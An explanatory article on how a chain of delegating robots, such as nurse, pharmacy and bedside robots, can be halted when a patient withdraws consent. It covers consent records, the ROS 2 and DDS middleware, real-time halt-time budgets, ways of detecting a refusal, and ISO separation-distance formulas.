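# Stopping a chain of robots when consent is withdrawn: timing guarantees and unsolved engineering problems

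## What does it mean to withdraw consent from a chain of robots?

Robots increasingly work in groups, where one machine takes an instruction from a person and passes parts of the job to other machines, which may pass parts of it on again. A delegation chain is a sequence of agents, each acting on all or part of a task it received from the one before. A person withdraws consent by ending permission they gave earlier, for all or part of the task. A halt signal is the message or physical signal that tells a machine to stop what it is doing because permission has ended. Withdrawal has a physical effect only once a halt signal has reached every machine still working on the task and those machines have stopped. Medical ethics has long had rules for patients who withdraw consent during a procedure. Distributed software also has rules about how late a message may be, but people wrote them for other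 problems.

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) describes a hospital case in which a patient agrees to let a nurse robot help with daily care. The nurse robot delegates the delivery of medicine to a pharmacy robot, which delegates giving it to the patient to a bedside robot. Hours may pass between the agreement and the dose. In Haklidir's version, the system eventually asks the patient again. Suppose instead that nobody asks, and the patient says no when the bedside robot is already approaching with a tablet.

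The patient gave permission to the nurse robot, which may now be in another ward. But the bedside robot has to stop, and it took no part in that conversation. The pharmacy robot may be preparing the next dose out of sight.

### How consent loses precision along the chain

Haklidir's name for the underlying problem is consent chain degradation: human consent becomes less specific, less valid and less suited to the circumstances as it passes from one agent to the next. He writes each step as

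Cᵢ = fᵢ(Cᵢ₋₁, δᵢ, εᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the consent in force after step i and fᵢ stands for whatever the delegating robot does to it. The term δᵢ is drift, the gap between what one robot meant to pass on and what the next one took it to mean. The term εᵢ covers changes in the surroundings since the person agreed. Nobody can compute this as it stands, and Haklidir offers it only as notation for reasoning about the problem.

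He gives four reasons why the problem is worse for robots than for software agents. Many physical acts are irreversible, so a robot cannot take back medicine once the patient has swallowed it. Consent can also become outdated, and a longer chain leaves more time for the patient to change their mind. Robots further down the chain lose track of the conditions and preferences that came with the original agreement. Finally, ordinary speech is vague. In his second scenario, a resident asks a home robot to "keep the house tidy", and two handovers later a delivery robot is throwing away food. Each robot's interpretation may be reasonable on its own, but the resident never agreed to the result.

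Haklidir's remedy starts with a structured consent record that specifies the person consenting, the actions they allow, the places or body regions where those actions may happen, the start and end times, any exclusions, and a yes-or-no flag for whether a robot may delegate the permission further. The flag defaults to "no". Under that default, the hospital chain should have ended at the first handover, because an agreement to "daily care assistance" from a nurse robot doesn't mention other robots. Haklidir does not apply the flag when he works through the case, although it would have settled the matter before any scoring began.

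The record is the first layer of his checking architecture, CoRVE, the Consent Runtime Verification Framework for Embodied Agents. The second layer keeps a graph of every delegation, showing which robot handed what to which, when, and with how much drift. It also calculates "scope creep", the share of the permissions a robot is acting on that the person did not grant. If a bedside robot acts on ten combinations of action, place and time, and the patient granted only seven of them, the scope creep is 0.3 (illustrative numbers). The third layer grades how irreversible each physical act is on a scale from 0 to 1. Opening a door scores below 0.3. Haklidir places surgical incisions and physical contact with a vulnerable person at 0.7 or above, where the robot must always ask the person for consent again.

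For everything below that line, CoRVE combines four quantities into one score:

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A

IR is irreversibility, Δt is the time since consent as a fraction of the longest time consent stays valid, D is the depth of the chain as a fraction of the longest chain allowed, and A is the vagueness of the original wording. The four weights add up to 1. For the tablet, Haklidir sets the weights at 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. He assumes an irreversibility of 0.6, three hours elapsed out of eight, a depth of three out of five, and a vagueness of 0.3. The resulting score of 0.495 is above his threshold of 0.45, so the system asks the patient again. Moving a pillow, with an irreversibility of 0.1, a shorter chain and clearer wording, scores 0.215 and goes ahead.

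All of these numbers are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If one hour had passed instead of three, the tablet would have scored 0.445 and fallen below the threshold. Haklidir accepts that the weights and the threshold need empirical work, and he describes his notation as conceptual scaffolding. He has not built a prototype or run any experiments.

A larger gap matters more here. None of the four quantities in the score changes when the patient says no. The pillow scores 0.215 whether the patient is content or shouting at the robot to go away. CoRVE checks permission before an action begins, and a withdrawal can come at any moment after that. Haklidir states the limitation himself: CoRVE does not yet model withdrawal, and carrying a halt signal through an active chain needs real-time guarantees across distributed middleware, such as ROS 2 running over DDS, which he calls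 an open engineering challenge. (He also compares four EU laws and finds that none of them deals with consent passing between robots.)

Parts of the design would still help. Someone can easily record a withdrawal by moving the end of the time window to the present or adding the tablet to the exclusions. The delegation graph would then list the robots to notify. The remaining problem is notifying them while one of them is moving.

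### Withdrawal compared with other ways of stopping

Clinical guidance describes fairly exactly what should happen when a patient withdraws consent. Under Public Health Wales' *Consent to Examination or Treatment Policy* (2026), a patient with the legal capacity to make the decision may withdraw consent at any time. If the patient objects during treatment, the professional should if at all possible stop, find out what the concern is, and explain the consequences of leaving the procedure unfinished. If the patient confirms the withdrawal and stopping carries no immediate risk, the professional ends the procedure at once. *Withdrawing consent*, by Medical Protection, which advises and defends doctors, gives the same order, with the doctor stopping as soon as it is safe and then explaining, without pressing the patient to carry on.

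The first "no" is therefore a provisional stop, and the confirmation makes it final. A withdrawal can also be partial. If a patient refuses one intervention, the professional must continue the other appropriate care the patient has agreed to, and must make sure the patient understands that they may accept the refused treatment later. Both documents address human staff, but a hospital has no obvious reason to give patients weaker protections when a robot does a nurse's work.

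Robots already have several ways of stopping, and each differs from withdrawal in who triggers it, how far it reaches and what may happen next.

| Event | Who or what triggers it | What it covers | What may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of consent | The person whose permission it was | The permission, or the part the person names, on every robot in the chain | Other care the person still accepts; the refused part only after fresh consent |
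| Task cancellation | Usually the program that requested the task | One task on one robot | Anything, including a new request for the same task |
| Pause | An operator or a supervising program | The current task | The same task, from where it left off |
| Protective stop | A safety device, such as a light curtain | The motion of the machine | The same program, sometimes automatically |
| Emergency stop | Anyone who can reach the button | All hazardous motion of the machine | Operation, after a deliberate reset |
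| Credential revocation | Whoever manages access rights | Later requests that depend on the credential | Access, once someone issues a new credential |

The protective stop is the easiest to confuse with a withdrawal because the two can look identical from the bedside, with the robot halting near the person. The OPC Foundation's *Terms*, part of an industry specification for exchanging data with robots, takes its definition from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. A protective stop interrupts motion for safeguarding and keeps the program logic so that the robot can restart easily. Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, calls this a safeguard stop, lists light curtains and safety scanners as typical triggers, and allows the robot to resume either automatically or after a manual reset. Automatic restart is sensible when a worker has leaned into the robot's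 path and then out again, but it would be wrong after a refusal. If the patient said no and drew back, the space in front of the arm would be clear and the arm would set off again with the tablet.

A robot does not restart by itself after an emergency stop. On a Universal Robots arm, the red button triggers a controlled stop and then cuts power to the drives. The company advises against using it routinely, but patients on a ward refuse tablets every day. Pressing the button on a bedside robot also stops it from helping the patient sit up, while the pharmacy robot carries on with the next dose unless both machines are wired to the same circuit.

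The trigger and the conditions for restarting distinguish these stops better than whether the motors keep their power. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a page from another manufacturer's manual, lists three settings for a protective stop alone: one removes drive power immediately, one removes it after the arm has stopped, and one keeps it on.

Cancelling the bedside robot's task comes closer to what the patient wants, but the nurse robot's planner may still have "give morning medicine" on its list and could request the task again. Revoking a credential, the digital proof that a robot may ask another for something, would block that new request. Revocation alone would not stop an arm already in motion, because the robot typically checks the credential when it accepts the job. Haklidir points to existing schemes for verifiable delegation built on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard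 for granting one program limited access to another, but notes that they cover only digital agents. A proper response to the patient's "no" probably has to stop the bedside robot quickly, cancel the tasks that led to its action, and prevent them from starting again without fresh consent.

### The software between the robots

Haklidir names ROS 2 and DDS because many robots run on them. ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is an open-source framework for building robot software out of communicating programs. Despite its name, it runs on an ordinary operating system such as Linux. Its basic unit is the node. *Nodes*, a page of the project's documentation, describes a node as a participant in the network that should do one logical thing and can communicate with nodes in the same process, in another process or on another machine. A bedside robot might have one node for its camera, one to plan movements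 and one to drive the arm.

Nodes exchange messages, which are packets of data with a fixed format. One way to send them is through a topic, a named channel that any number of nodes, including none, can publish or subscribe to. As ROS 2's *Topics* explains, a subscriber does not generally know which publisher sent a given piece of data. This lets engineers swap one node for another without changing the rest. One message on a "halt" topic can reach every robot that subscribes, but a node can also publish to a topic with no subscribers, and a topic provides no reply to confirm that any robot has stopped. A robot that needs to know who sent "halt" must take an extra step to find out.

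With a service, one node sends a request and another sends back a response, which suits short jobs. For long ones, such as moving an arm to a position, ROS 2 has actions, which add progress reports and a final result. Of the three interfaces, only actions support cancellation, according to the comparison in ROS 2's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)*.

The middleware is the software layer underneath, which carries messages between programs on one or several machines. By default, ROS 2 uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a publish-and-subscribe standard with free and commercial implementations from several vendors. DDS lets nodes find one another without a central server and lets engineers choose how each stream of data is handled. The ROS 2 documentation lists eProsima's Fast DDS as the default and Zenoh as an alternative that does not use DDS. It also warns that different vendors'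 DDS products often work together but are not guaranteed to. This matters for a hospital whose nurse, pharmacy and bedside robots come from three manufacturers.

### Why a good average is not a guarantee

Engineers call a system "real-time" when the correctness of its work depends on when the work finishes. In *Introduction to Real-time Systems*, an article written for the design of ROS 2, Kay (2016) warns against equating "real-time" with "fast". A real-time system can be slow, as long as it is certain to finish a given task by a given time.

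The usual labels for real-time systems describe the consequences of a missed deadline. In a hard real-time system, missing a deadline means the system has failed; Kay's examples include autopilots and planetary rovers. A soft real-time system is designed to meet its deadlines but can miss some and keep working, as when a video stutters. Kay places firm real-time systems between the two: a late result is worthless, but the system keeps working. A halt signal for the bedside robot fits the hard category best. If it arrives after the robot has put the tablet in the patient's mouth, the system has failed to do what the patient asked. A late halt signal is still worth acting on, though, because it can stop the rest of the task.

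A hard real-time guarantee is a proven upper limit on a delay under stated assumptions. Measurements of typical behaviour cannot replace it. Suppose engineers send 1,000 halt messages to the bedside robot, and 990 take 20 milliseconds while the other ten take two seconds. The average delay is just under 40 milliseconds. An arm approaching at 25 centimetres per second would travel one centimetre during the average delay but half a metre during a two-second delay, which may be the whole distance to the patient. A robot that receives one halt signal a day would have a two-second delay three or four times a year.

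Such delays have ordinary causes. One of Kay's examples is the page fault, which happens when a program needs data that is not in working memory. The processor then has to wait an unpredictable time while the computer fetches the data from disk. A thousand tests may never trigger a page fault if the computer is lightly loaded when they are run.

Recording the longest delay as well as the average helps, but only partly. ROS 2 can collect statistics on a topic, including the average, minimum and maximum age of messages on arrival. The maximum is only the longest delay recorded so far, and it leaves out messages that never arrive. Even if no recorded delay has exceeded 80 milliseconds, somebody has to analyse the system and show why a longer delay cannot happen before that limit can be guaranteed.

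### From the word "no" to standstill

Halt time is the time from the person's act of withdrawal to the end of the motion or effect it was meant to stop. In the hospital case it has six stages.

1. Recognition. A microphone, camera or button picks up the patient's act, and software identifies it as a refusal. Speech takes time to say as well as to process.
2. Decision. Some part of the system works out what the refusal covers (this tablet, all medicine, all help) and which robots it concerns.
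3. Message hops. The halt signal travels from machine to machine. If it follows the path of the delegation, it goes from the nurse robot to the pharmacy robot and only then to the bedside robot. A direct message would save a hop, but the sender would need to know that the bedside robot is involved.
4. Waiting in software. The message has arrived, but the program that should act on it is busy with something else.
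5. Actuator response. The robot's controller passes the command to the motors or brakes, and these take a moment to react.
6. Braking. The arm or the wheels slow down and come to rest. A faster or heavier robot needs longer.

When the stages follow one another, the halt time is their sum:

T(halt) = T(recognition) + T(decision) + T(hops) + T(waiting) + T(actuator) + T(braking)

The hop and waiting terms grow with the length of the chain, because each robot that relays the signal adds another hop and another wait.

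Engineers can prove an upper limit on the total time only if they can prove one for every stage, however fast some stages are. The total limit is the sum of the stage limits. *Real-time ROS 2*, documentation from the chip maker Xilinx, applies the same logic to a single robot, where engineers can guarantee real-time behaviour in ROS 2 only if every layer of software and hardware above and below it also has a time limit. A certified brake on the bedside robot therefore limits only the time taken by the last stage.

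The sum also has to hold for each robot separately. The bedside robot may stop within a second while the pharmacy robot, which received the signal later or not at all, sends out another tablet. The halt time for the patient's withdrawal as a whole runs until the last robot has stopped.

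## Who can withdraw consent, and how does the system recognise it?

In the hospital example, the patient gave permission and is about to receive the tablet, so it is obvious whose "no" counts. Often these roles belong to different people. A daughter may have agreed on behalf of a father with dementia, a nurse may be supervising the robot, and the man in the next bed may just want the machine to keep away from him.

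*When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) draws on the law of torts (civil wrongs such as battery) to work out what consent could mean for robots. Actual consent is a person's willingness to permit an act. Apparent consent exists when the person is not willing but whoever acts reasonably believes they are. A nurse taking a silent patient's blood pressure may rely on apparent consent until she learns that the patient objects. Presumed consent covers acts the person would have agreed to if there had been time to ask, such as pushing a child out of traffic.

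A "no" ends both actual and apparent consent for anyone who has heard it. The pharmacy robot hasn't received the refusal, so its designers could argue that it was still acting on apparent consent. That argument is weaker if they never built a way for the refusal to reach the robot.

Lintvedt (2024) points out in *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* that robotics researchers tend to treat consent as a matter of personal data, although a robot also intrudes on a person's body and space. The paper also argues that valid consent to an AI-driven robot may be impossible to obtain, because people cannot understand its intentions and capabilities well enough to give more than a simple yes or no. If that is right, being able to stop the robot matters more, because a patient who can't follow how three robots divide up the morning's work can still tell that an arm is too close.

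### Whose "no" counts?

The person the robot touches has the strongest claim to withdraw consent, even if they may lack the legal capacity to decide. A robot cannot assess capacity in the second before contact, but it can stop and leave that question to staff.

Haklidir's consent record names one consenting person, but guardians and relatives may also have a say. He suggests extending the record to a group with a "consensus function", which he leaves open. The effect of a withdrawal depends on that function. If all three members of a family must agree, one "no" ends the permission, but under majority rule the permission stands if the other two still agree. Unanimity seems safer for anything that touches a body, with the patient's own refusal enough to stop the robot whatever the relatives think.

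Bystanders may have no consent to withdraw because they never gave any. In Haklidir's industrial scenario, a worker agrees to share a workspace with one robot, which then gets a logistics robot to reroute materials and change the layout. The worker never agreed to the second robot but has good reason to stop it. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a design guide, describes consent as spread across direct users, bystanders and the institutions that deploy the robot. A bystander's objection should probably keep the robot out of that person's space without cancelling someone else's treatment.

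Some systems give the decision to the owner. Under RCAN's *Consent Wire Protocol v1.5*, a message format for permissions between robots, the owner of the robot that will take the commands signs the grant, which can last from about a minute to a year. The protocol has messages for requesting, granting and denying consent, but none for withdrawing it, and no field for the patient the robot will touch. The owner's signature is a sensible way to control access to the robot, but it doesn't show that the patient agreed.

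Someone else can also hold the stop button on a person's behalf. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops where dancers moved close to robot arms while another person held the button. One operator pressed it when an arm came near a dancer's thigh. She said afterwards that she had been unsure whether she had pressed it properly, and had worried about interrupting someone who was enjoying herself. A nurse holding the button for a patient is a useful backup, but she may hesitate for reasons the patient would not share.

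### How quickly can a machine recognise a refusal?

Each way of withdrawing depends on something the patient may be unable to do, and each can go wrong in both directions.

| Way of withdrawing | What the person must do | Possible cause of a missed refusal | Possible cause of a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Reach it and press | The button has slipped out of reach | Someone leans on it |
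| Hold-to-run switch | Keep hold, then let go | The hand clenches in fright | The person falls asleep |
| Speech | Say a word the system accepts | A weak voice, or different words | Another patient says the word |
| Gesture | Move in view of a camera | A blanket or a nurse blocks the view | The person waves to a visitor |
| Pulling or pushing | Move against the arm | The person draws back without touching it | The person leans on the arm for support |

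The published delays are hard to compare, because researchers start and stop the clock at different moments.

With a button, most of the delay is human. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) divides it into noticing the movement (typically 50 to 200 milliseconds), deciding whether it is a threat, and reaching the button. The reaching time follows Fitts' law, commonly written as

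T = a + b·log₂(2D/W)

where D is the distance to the button, W is its width, and a and b are constants fitted to measurements. Doubling the distance adds the same time as halving the button's width. The decision can fail in two ways, with the person missing a real threat or stopping a harmless movement. In a pilot experiment with nine men, the distance the arm travelled before they stopped it rose in line with its speed.

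The electronics can be much faster. *Athena* (2026), a paper on a rescue robot, tested a low-cost wireless stop button by switching it 1,000 times in each of five settings. The signal took 8 milliseconds on average with a clear view at 12 metres, and 33 milliseconds through a stone wall, with a maximum of 128. These times exclude the person's reaction, and they measure power coming back on rather than going off. The robot also stops if it receives nothing for 300 milliseconds, so losing the radio link stops it even if nobody pressed the button. *CALM* (2026) uses a measure closer to what the person experiences. Participants press a button when they want an approaching robot to stop, and the researchers record the distance left once it has fully stopped.

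With a hold-to-run switch, the robot moves only while the person keeps the switch pressed. Few robot studies seem to have timed how quickly people release one. The nearest evidence comes from Brenner and Smeets's *How Can You Best Measure Reaction Times?*, in which people lifted a finger from a switch when they heard a tone. Less vigorous movements took longer to release the switch. Frail patients may therefore be slower to release a hold-to-run switch, although the experiment involved neither patients nor robots.

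Speech suits someone who cannot reach or grip. Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, tested a spoken "stop" on a small arm mounted on a wheelchair. A detector on a local laptop listens continuously and sends the command straight to the arm's controller, without using a network or a language model. The arm stopped in all 20 trials, a median of 210 milliseconds after the end of the word. That figure covers several stages of the halt time, including the arm's own stopping, but not the time taken to say the word. As an illustration, if the word takes 400 milliseconds to say, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels ten centimetres while the person is speaking and up to about five more before it stops.

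Twenty successes in 20 trials is weak evidence of reliability. A system that missed one "stop" in eight would score 20 out of 20 about 7% of the time. Xiao and Cossovich tested the system with lab members, and their study with wheelchair users is still under ethics review. They give no rate of false stops.

Other designs are slower or harder to judge. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a robot that sends speech to an online recognition service in one-second chunks, so a word near the start of a chunk waits most of a second before processing begins. The system recognised 94% of commands. That is good enough for starting an assembly task, but if "stop" did no better than average, the robot would miss about one refusal in 17. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), three people tested a ROS 2 speech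 program that detected "STOP" in every trial and kept the robot stopped until the user said "OKAY". On a ward, "okay" is a risky restart command because patients often say it to nurses.

All of these systems also depend on the person saying particular words, but a patient refusing a tablet may well say "no", "I've had that one" or nothing at all.

A patient can refuse without words by pushing the robot's arm away. Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots*, used the sensors in an arm's joints to recognise taps, grabs and pushes (which included pulls). Average detection delays ranged from 45 to 68 milliseconds across their models and two test positions. These averages exclude delays over 150 milliseconds, which the study counted as errors. The models missed between 0.1% and 4.4% of contact and reported contact in 2%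 to 8% of the cases where there was none. Some of these false alarms occurred because models were slow to register the end of a real touch, which matters little once the robot has stopped. The larger difficulty is interpreting the push, since a patient may push an arm to refuse it or to steady himself.

Cameras can track a person who draws back before the robot touches them. The system in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) predicts a person's movement in a median of 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer. Knowing where the body will be is enough to avoid a collision, but not to tell whether the person is refusing or just stretching. Recognising what someone is doing can take far longer. In *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026), ten people performed 50 actions in total, and the robot took an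 average of 5.34 seconds to respond correctly, with a median of 3.54 seconds. For pulling, it took 10.80 seconds. These times include the person's own response, because timing started when the experimenter gave the instruction, but even half the average would be too slow for an arm already near the patient's mouth.

A designer can combine detection methods and stop the robot when any one of them detects a refusal. Suppose speech recognition misses 6% of refusals and touch detection misses 4%. If their errors are independent, both methods miss only 0.24% of refusals. Suppose also that they give false alarms in 2% and 3% of safe approaches. The robot then stops needlessly in about 5% of them. Independence is doubtful, though, because a very weak patient may both speak too softly and push too lightly to be detected.

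### "Not the medicine, but stay"

Once the system recognises a refusal, it must still work out what the refusal covers. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish cues that deny consent, revoke it, withhold it for now or attach a condition. At the bedside, "not yet" means the robot should come back later, and "only with water" means it may continue once there is a glass of water on the table. "Not the medicine, but stay" is a partial withdrawal, which can be recorded as an exclusion in Haklidir's record if the software has understood the sentence.

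A bare "no" is harder to interpret because the patient hasn't specified what to stop. The bedside robot might be offering her a tablet with one arm and supporting her back with the other. If it stops too little, it gives her medicine she refused, and if it stops too much, it could take away support she still wants.

One way to choose is to compare the likely harms for each action separately. Let p be the probability that the refusal covers the action, G the harm of going on if it does, and H the harm of stopping if it does not. Stopping causes less expected harm when

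p > H / (G + H)

Suppose a patient says an unclear "no" while one robot arm is giving her a tablet and another is supporting her back. If giving a refused tablet is, for illustration, nine times as bad as pausing a wanted one, the robot should stop the tablet when there is more than a 10% chance that she meant the "no". If wrongly letting go of her back is nine times as bad as wrongly holding on, it should let go only when that chance is above 90%. The same "no" would then stop the first arm and leave the second in place. Someone has to set these ratios, and the patient may disagree with the designer about them.

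Sarathy and colleagues ask whether a robot should act on a cue at once or first ask for confirmation. In the tablet case, the robot should stop first and then ask, as clinicians do, because asking first would use up the time in which stopping could still help.

### Should the robot check who said "stop"?

Xiao and Cossovich point out that the microphone picks up a caregiver's speech as easily as the user's. Their system requires a wake phrase before a task but not before "stop", so a stranger in the room could halt the arm.

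Checking the speaker's voice would exclude some strangers, but also some patients. If, for illustration, the detector catches 98% of genuine refusals and the voice check accepts 95% of those, the robot obeys only about 93%. The check also takes time. It has only one syllable to analyse in "stop", and a frightened patient may not sound like her recording.

Letting a language model judge doesn't solve this. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) gave the models controlling a simulated home robot different written instructions on how far to trust spoken warnings. Every instruction that reduced false halts also made the models respond less to genuine hazards. A model that receives only a transcript cannot verify who spoke, so Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the speaker before passing the text to the model. They did not test such a check, and it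 might do better.

Messages between robots are easier to authenticate. The nurse robot can digitally sign the halt signal, but the signature shows the bedside robot only which machine sent it. An expired key could also make the bedside robot reject a genuine halt, so it would be safer for the robot to stop first and check the signature while stationary.

The common answer is that anyone may stop the robot, but only an authorised person may restart it. This works well for the tablet, because a false halt means a few minutes' delay and a nurse's visit, while a missed one means the robot gives medicine to someone who refused it. Repeated malicious halts could still deprive a patient of care, and the harm is greater if one shouted word stops every robot in the chain. A designer could let an unverified halt stop only the robot in front of the speaker, and ask staff to confirm it before the other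 robots stop. The pharmacy robot would then keep working until staff confirm, even when the refusal is real.

### When the robot is holding someone up

The rule assumes that a stopped robot is harmless, which may not be true of MammoBot, the pair of robot arms described in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). The arms support patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays, when staff can't hold the patient because of the radiation. Tests with a weighted mannequin indicated that the arms need a payload capacity of 8 to 14 kilograms. Either the patient or the radiographer can stop the motion by voice or through the controls, and an operator supervises recovery. A separate emergency stop disables the motors immediately.

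The patient may say "stop" because the position hurts. She may fall if the arms give way, but if they freeze, they hold her in the position she is trying to leave, and she has no authority to restart them. A stranger's "stop" could trap her in the same way.

Stefanakos and colleagues plan for the end of a session, whether the imaging is complete or someone has stopped it early. MammoBot's arms become compliant, yielding when pushed, for the few seconds until the support team takes over. This works if the support team is seconds away. MammoBot is still a prototype, and its developers have demonstrated it with one of their own researchers in the patient's place.

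When a robot is supporting a patient's weight, the authorisation rule needs an exception. Anyone should be able to stop the next movement, but the patient also needs a way to request a release or lowering movement that staff have approved in advance. This should not give her permission to restart the whole procedure. Which movement is safe depends on the machine and how it is holding her. A "stop" should also call someone to the room, because a patient who cannot hold herself up needs another person to take her weight.

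## How soon must the robots stop?

The deadline for a halt signal depends on where the bedside robot is when the patient refuses. There is plenty of time when the arm is two metres away, but almost none once the tablet is at her lips. Engineers can calculate the deadline from the arm's distance, speed and braking.

### A time budget for the tablet

Suppose the patient keeps still while the arm moves straight towards her at a steady speed v. After she refuses, the arm carries on at that speed for a delay t, then slows at a constant rate a until it stops. The distance it needs is

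distance = v·t + v²/(2a) + m

The first term is the distance the arm covers before it starts to brake. The second is the braking distance, because braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2. The margin m allows for errors in the measured positions and small movements by the patient. The arm stops in time if the total is no more than the clearance, the gap between the arm and the patient when she refuses.

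Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 1.0 m/s², with a clearance of 0.60 m and a margin of 0.10 m. Braking takes 0.5 seconds and 0.125 m. Subtracting the margin and the braking distance from the clearance leaves 0.375 m, which the arm covers in 0.75 seconds before braking. If recognising the refusal takes 0.30 seconds, 0.45 seconds remain for all other stages before braking starts.

Even the slowest halt signal has to meet that limit. The 0.30 seconds is probably too short for speech, since a word may take longer than that to say. If recognition took 0.60 seconds, only 0.15 seconds would remain.

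Slowing the arm helps more than improving its brakes. Halving the arm's speed would raise the total delay allowed from 0.75 to almost 1.9 seconds, while brakes that stopped it instantly would raise the delay allowed only to 1.0 second. At 1.0 m/s, braking would use up the whole half metre and leave no time for a signal.

The patient may also refuse later than the budget assumes. If she says no when the tablet is 0.35 m away, an arm still moving at 0.5 m/s has 0.25 seconds before it must brake, which is less than recognition alone takes. The arm therefore has to slow down as it gets closer. For a clearance c, the highest speed that still leaves room for a delay t is

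v = √(a²t² + 2a(c − m)) − a·t

| Clearance when the patient refuses | Delay allowed at a constant 0.5 m/s | Highest speed that allows 0.75 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 0.75 s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0.25 s | 0.28 m/s |
| 0.20 m | None; the arm cannot stop in time | 0.12 m/s |
| 0.10 m | None; the arm cannot stop in time | 0 |

An arm that keeps to the right-hand column can stop for a refusal at any point before the last ten centimetres.

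### When the person is moving too

If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed safety engineers usually assume, they cover 0.8 m during the half second of braking alone, which is more than the entire clearance. Even if the arm began braking at once, the two would meet after about 0.3 seconds with the arm still moving. No message is fast enough to prevent that, so the robot must already be further away or moving more slowly.

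A nurse or visitor might walk into the robot arm, and a patient in bed can reach out towards it. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives 2.0 m/s as the standard speed for a moving hand or arm.

The usual way to set the distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It defines a protective separation distance, the shortest gap allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces the formula:

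Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
- Sr is the distance the robot covers while it reacts.
- Ss is the robot's braking distance.
- C is how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Sr and Ss are the first two terms of the bedside calculation, and the last three terms serve the same purpose as its margin. Only Sh is new, and it is often the largest. With the illustrative figures and a 0.75-second delay, the robot would need 2.60 m of separation, including 2.0 m for the person's walking (Sh). If the bedside robot detected the person with its own sensor and began braking after 0.10 seconds, it would need only 1.24 m. The bedside robot should therefore use its own sensors and controller to keep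 clear of a walking person, since relaying the signal through the nurse robot would more than double the distance needed.

Engineers can also turn the formula round to find the highest safe speed at a given distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. For a robot that brakes at a constant rate, the result is

v(max) = √(vₕ² + (a·Tr)² + 2a(S − C)) − a·Tr − vₕ

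where vₕ is the person's speed, Tr the reaction time and S the current distance, and C now covers all the uncertainty. At 0.60 m and a reaction time of 0.10 seconds, the bedside arm could move at 0.19 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds the answer is negative, so no speed is safe.

Some systems use a simpler rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear, slows in proportion to how far a person has entered the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. For the bedside robot with the 0.10-second reaction time, an inner boundary at 0.26 m and an outer one at 1.24 m would satisfy the formula. At 0.75 m, halfway between them, the arm would move at half speed and the formula would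 require 0.72 m of separation.

The gap between a person and a robot can keep shrinking while the robot brakes, so checking only the current distance is not enough. The controller in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts the smallest gap over the whole braking movement and limits the robot accordingly. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that let a robot keep working about 0.2 m from a person by calculating everywhere the two could be in the next moments. These methods need continuous measurements of the person's position, which a camera may not get if a patient is under a blanket.

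### What the current standards cover

ISO/TS 15066 began as a supplement to the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and found that the separation formulas are now in Annex L of Part 2. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to comply with the standard and relies on the separation method must follow it.

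None of this applies to the bedside robot, because the scope of ISO 10218-2 excludes medical uses, the healthcare of a person and places open to the public (ISO, 2025). The standard might cover the pharmacy robot if it works in a staff-only dispensary, because pharmaceutical workplaces count as industrial. A hospital can still use the formulas for the bedside robot, but it would have to justify the numbers it puts into them.

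ISO 13855 deals with a related problem, the placing of light curtains, pressure mats and other safeguards around machines. Pilz gives the basic formula in the 2024 edition as

S = K·T + D + Z

where K is the person's approach speed, T the time the whole system takes to respond, D the distance someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts, and Z an allowance for such things as measurement error and worn brakes. (The standard writes D as D with the subscript DS.) When the machine itself can move towards the person, a further term covers the distance it travels. For a machine that holds its speed until it brakes, this term reduces to v·t + v²/(2a), the same expression as in the bedside budget. The illustrative figures give 0.50 m either way. The full term also allows for a machine that is still speeding up when the safeguard reacts.

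T in ISO 13855 starts and ends at different points from halt time. It starts when the sensor is triggered (ISO, 2024), so it leaves out the time a patient spends saying "no" or reaching for a button. It ends when the system has achieved the "intended risk reduction", which can happen while parts of the machine are still moving. For example, an arm that is already withdrawing the tablet might have met the patient's wishes before it comes to rest.

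The approach speeds also rest on assumptions that suit a factory better than a ward. The standard covers people aged 14 and over and leaves out running, jumping and falling, so the calculation does not cover a patient who slips out of bed towards the robot. ISO 10218-2 came out three months after the new ISO 13855 but still refers to the 2010 edition, and under its rules for dated references, the older edition applies.

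### How quickly real robots stop

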